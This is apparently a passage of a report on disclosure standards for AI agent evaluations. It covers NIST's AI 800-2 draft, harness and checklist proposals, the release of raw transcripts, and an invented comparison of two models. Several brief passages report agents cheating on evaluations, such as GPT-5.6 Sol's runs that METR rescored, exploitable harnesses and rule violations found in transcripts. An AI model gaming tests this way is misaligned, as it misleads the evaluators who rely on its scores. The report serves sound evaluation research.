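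| AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | The harness | Sensitivity to wording | Tokens, time, money and stopping conditions | Attempts per task, and variation from sampling and choice of tasks |

The Harness Card has seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the harness logs), verification and governance (what the agent may do). Zhang and colleagues publish a completed card for their full harness and a longer specification of all three harnesses. According to the specification, the minimal harness had a context cap of about 200,000 tokens and offered every tool, while the other two had a cap of 32,000 and offered only relevant tools. Their harness effect therefore includes a difference in context budget, which a reader could easily miss in a table of scores.

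The card has serious gaps for comparing model sizes. It has a field for the parser but not the chat template, and Wang and Sang's experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder worked only when the two matched. It also has no field for the precision of the weights, so two evaluators could complete identical cards while one ran the same model at 4 bits and the other at 16.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, mainly for people who build benchmarks. The checklist covers whether a task requires the intended skill, whether the grading is correct, and how the builders report results. Zhu and colleagues describe a flaw in tau-bench, which can count an empty response as a success. An evaluator could disclose every setting of a tau-bench run without revealing that flaw.

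### NIST's draft and the guidance that builds on it

NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, and it still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, and invited comments until 31 March. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a separate draft about measuring how much AI helps people do a task.

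According to Princeton University researchers in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST wants evaluators to document their settings, analyse uncertainty, share evaluation details and qualify their claims. NIST also suggests that they consider publishing results for each task as well as averages, and lists releasing transcripts (full records of what the agent did) as an emerging practice. According to the Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft's coverage of agents includes the harness, budgets and stopping conditions.

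The Princeton researchers object that NIST treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves. With a single run per task, an agent that fails the same 30% of tasks every time gets the same 70% score as one that fails a different 30% on each run. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't predict when the second will fail.

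Ten governments and institutions, including the US, the UK and the EU, built on NIST's draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guidance is for outside evaluators and leaves agent evaluations out of its scope, referring readers to NIST's draft and to Zhu and colleagues instead. Two of its recommendations are still useful for agents:

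- Evaluators should always grade every model's output in the same way, but whether they use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.
- Evaluators who tune a protocol should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a log would show whether one model received more tuning than another.

Canada's industry department, ISED, sets out general principles for all kinds of evaluator in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It describes them as consistent with NIST's draft and the international guidance. An evaluator would still need a more detailed list to decide, for example, whether to publish a chat template.

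OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, described in the previous section, is more specific about which harness to use and how to label the result.

### Who has adopted them?

All of these proposals are voluntary. The closest thing to a requirement is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, but developers choose whether to sign it.

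So far, the clearest adopters of NIST's draft are other groups that write guidance, such as the international network. There is much less evidence that evaluators publish their results in any of these forms. Even people who propose a standard may not follow all of it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, recommend three measures of how an agent behaves during a run, including how often it recovers from an error, but didn't calculate them for their own grid.

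Shared formats may spread faster, because using them makes evaluators' results easier to find and compare. EvalEval displays results that evaluators submit in a common format called Every Eval Ever. Evaluators can also post the scores on the model's page at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. The format has fields for the temperature, maximum tokens and harness, and for the plan and limits of agent evaluations, but these fields alone wouldn't expose a mismatched parser.

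### Why raw records matter more than descriptions

A description of an evaluation covers only the choices the evaluator thought to mention. If the evaluator also publishes the prompts, raw replies, tool results and everything the grader used, other people can score the same runs under a different rule. Wang and Sang rescored their own records and found 92 correct calls in replies that had scored zero. METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's runs twice, counting its cheating first as failure and then as success.

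Reasonable people could disagree about which rule is right in such cases. An evaluator who publishes the score under only one rule makes that decision for every reader, even if the report states the rule clearly. *Rollout Cards*, by Masters and colleagues, argues for publishing the records of agent runs.

Records also help people find problems they weren't looking for. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI, the NIST centre behind AI 800-2, describes using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating. The Princeton researchers checked tau-bench transcripts to see whether agents followed the rules they were given. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which an overall score can't show.

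Results for each task are useful even without full transcripts, because readers need them to compare two models task by task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing these results in a standardized form should be required, and introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items.

The records need to be complete to be useful for rescoring. They should include each reply before parsing, the files the agent left behind, and the grader's code and output. For example, some calls may be missing from Wang and Sang's cut-off replies.

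Rescoring has limits, however. If a parser missed a call, the records can show that the call was correct, but not what the agent would have done with the result. To find out how a model performs in another harness or with a larger budget, someone has to run it again.

### Current practice at Hugging Face

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide Hugging Face published in November 2026, argues that keeping methods, code and data private makes an evaluation harder for others to examine or build on.

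In the guide's main example, a laboratory task, the agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a graphene sample's light spectrum and estimate how many defects the sample has. According to *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, a script that only read off the peak heights got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide's grader also checks the fitted values for each peak.

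They then ran six models three times on each task. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times, but only two failures were bad fits. In the other 11, the model left no results file. Both kinds of failure got the same score, and they found the difference only in the records. The tasks were a small development set, so the result is weak evidence of how these models compare in general.

The guide also cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when the agents had more time per task, so the auditors attributed it to the time limit rather than to a difference in ability. A reader who saw only the harness names and scores would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

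A companion post, *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026), describes running six open models on a private engineering benchmark from Google. Hugging Face's servers ran the agents' environments and stored the records. This removes one obstacle to sharing the records, because evaluators no longer have to arrange separate storage for them.

### A minimum report for a comparison across sizes

None of the proposals above covers everything that can distort a comparison between a small model and a large one. The next table combines their most useful items with the faults described in earlier sections. The models in it, Heron-4B and Heron-32B, and all their results are invented. Each model attempted 500 tasks once, and the harness treated any reply without a recognised tool call as a final answer.

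| Item | Error it exposes | Heron-4B | Heron-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, parameters and precision | A difference in precision that looks like an effect of size | Release 2.1, 4.0 billion, 8 bits | Release 2.1, 32.1 billion, 8 bits |
| Host, server version, sampling settings and dates | Host faults, or a changed model under the same name | Own machine, server 1.8, temperature 0.7, 3–4 November | Same, 5–7 November |
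| Exact chat template and parser | A mismatch that hides calls | Template digest 7c1e, parser 2.0 | Same |
| Silent calls | Lost calls that look like a refusal to use tools | 34 of 6,000 | 3 of 5,000 |
| Attempts with at least one call | Wording that discourages tool use | 470 of 500 | 495 of 500 |
| Harness version, prompts and tool descriptions | A harness effect that looks like a model effect | Harness 3.2, unmodified, all text published | Same |
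| Score under each of five wordings, 100 tasks each | A lead that depends on phrasing | 36, 29, 42, 35 and 38% | 58, 61, 57, 54 and 60% |
| Benchmark version, tasks, environment digest and grader version | An undeclared subset, or a changed test | Version 1.3, all 500 tasks, digest 9ab4, grader 1.1 | Same |
| Caps | Unequal budgets | 30 steps, 200,000 tokens, 30 minutes | Same |
| What ended each run | A budget or interface problem that looks like a lack of ability | Model finished 376, silent call 34, step cap 70, token cap 6, time cap 4, host error 10 | Model finished 469, silent call 3, step cap 12, token cap 8, time cap 4, host error 4 |
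| Failures when the model finished | Format errors that look like wrong answers | 184 wrong, 12 unreadable | 176 wrong, 3 unreadable |
| Score in the shared harness, with 95% interval | A difference due to chance | 36%, plus or minus 4 points | 58%, plus or minus 4 points |
| Tasks that only this model solved | An interval that ignores the shared tasks | 30 | 140 |
| Score after equal tuning | A shared harness that suits one model badly | 44% | 61% |
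| Uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and hardware time | A lead that comes from more computation | 6, 34 and 2 million; 15 hours on one graphics card | 5, 28 and 1.5 million; 45 hours on the same card |
| Raw records | A scoring rule that favours one model | Published for all 500 tasks | Same |

The evaluator should also report the results of the conformance test described earlier. Where an item is missing, the evaluator should write "unknown" or "not run", because an empty cell could mean that the evaluator found nothing, didn't check or chose not to answer.

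In this example, silent calls look trivial as a share of all calls. For Heron-4B they are less than 0.6%. But each one ended a run, so they affected almost 7% of the runs. If a parser misses each call independently with probability s, the chance that it misses at least one of m calls is

1 − (1 − s)^m

If 0.57% of calls are silent, independently of one another, and each run makes 12 calls, 6.6% of runs will contain at least one silent call. This percentage rises with the length of the task, so an evaluator should report both the share of calls that were silent and the number of runs that contained one.

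A reader can use the table to estimate how much the interface contributed to the gap. Heron-4B solved 180 of the 376 tasks on which it finished, or 48%. At the same rate, it would have solved about 16 more in the 34 runs that ended with a silent call. The same adjustment adds about two tasks for Heron-32B. With both adjustments, Heron-32B's lead falls from 22 points to about 19. This estimate is rough because the interrupted tasks may have been harder than average.

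The reader can also check a more extreme case, in which all 90 of the Heron-4B runs stopped by caps and host errors had succeeded and none of the larger model's stopped runs had. Heron-4B would then have scored 54% and still trailed. If all 34 runs with silent calls had succeeded too, it would have scored 61% and led. The evaluator should therefore fix the parser and rerun those tasks, which takes far fewer runs than repeating the whole benchmark.

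### Objections to disclosure

Most items in the table take little work to report, because the harness already has the information and only needs to save it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that the overhead per result is close to zero once a team has set this up. The saved text also takes up little space. Zhang and colleagues used 261 million tokens in their grid, or about a gigabyte of text at four characters per token, and much of that is the same material sent again at each step.

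The main expense is extra runs, which tuning and repeated attempts require. Testing several prompt wordings needn't add runs, since the evaluator can divide the tasks among them. Costs vary widely. Zhang and colleagues' whole grid cost about $216, while Kapoor and colleagues expected running a single model on one web benchmark to cost about $20,000. An evaluator who can't afford a tuned comparison can still publish everything else and write "not run" for that item.

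Developers of closed models rarely reveal parameter counts, precision, templates or parsers, so an outside evaluator may be unable to fill in several rows. Writing "unknown" in those rows at least warns readers that an apparent effect of size might have another cause. A company that wants to keep its system prompt secret can publish a hash of it so that others can confirm that two runs used the same prompt. But someone independent still has to read the prompt to judge whether it favours one of the models.

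Transcripts often contain the task and sometimes a correct solution. If an evaluator publishes them, later models may be trained on them and score higher without being more capable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk, which conflicts with the case for releasing raw records.

An evaluator can release different parts of an evaluation to different people. According to the Korean summary, the Hugging Face guide includes a table of what to publish and what to protect among the tasks, environment, grader, records and results. For a private benchmark, an evaluator might publish complete records for a few practice tasks, list every other task by code number with only a pass or fail result, and let independent auditors examine the unpublished material. The public could then check the statistics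 but not rescore the private tasks, so the auditors would need permission to publish their own scores.

Two evaluators can fill in every row of a disclosure form and still have used different harnesses, tasks and budgets. Readers could then see that the scores aren't comparable, but not which model is better. An average disclosure score can also reward papers for reporting the easy items. Under Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scheme, a paper that started reporting its token counts would gain as much as one that went from omitting its harness to fully specifying it.

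Disclosure doesn't fix a bad test either, since an evaluator can disclose an unreliable grader's exact version and still get wrong scores from it. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits of widely used agent benchmarks often find unreliable graders, harnesses that agents can exploit, contaminated data and missing statistical tests. An evaluator can catch some of these faults before running any model by submitting two controls: an agent that does nothing and a script that takes a known shortcut, like the one that read off the heights of the peaks. If either scores well, the evaluator should repair the grader before comparing models.
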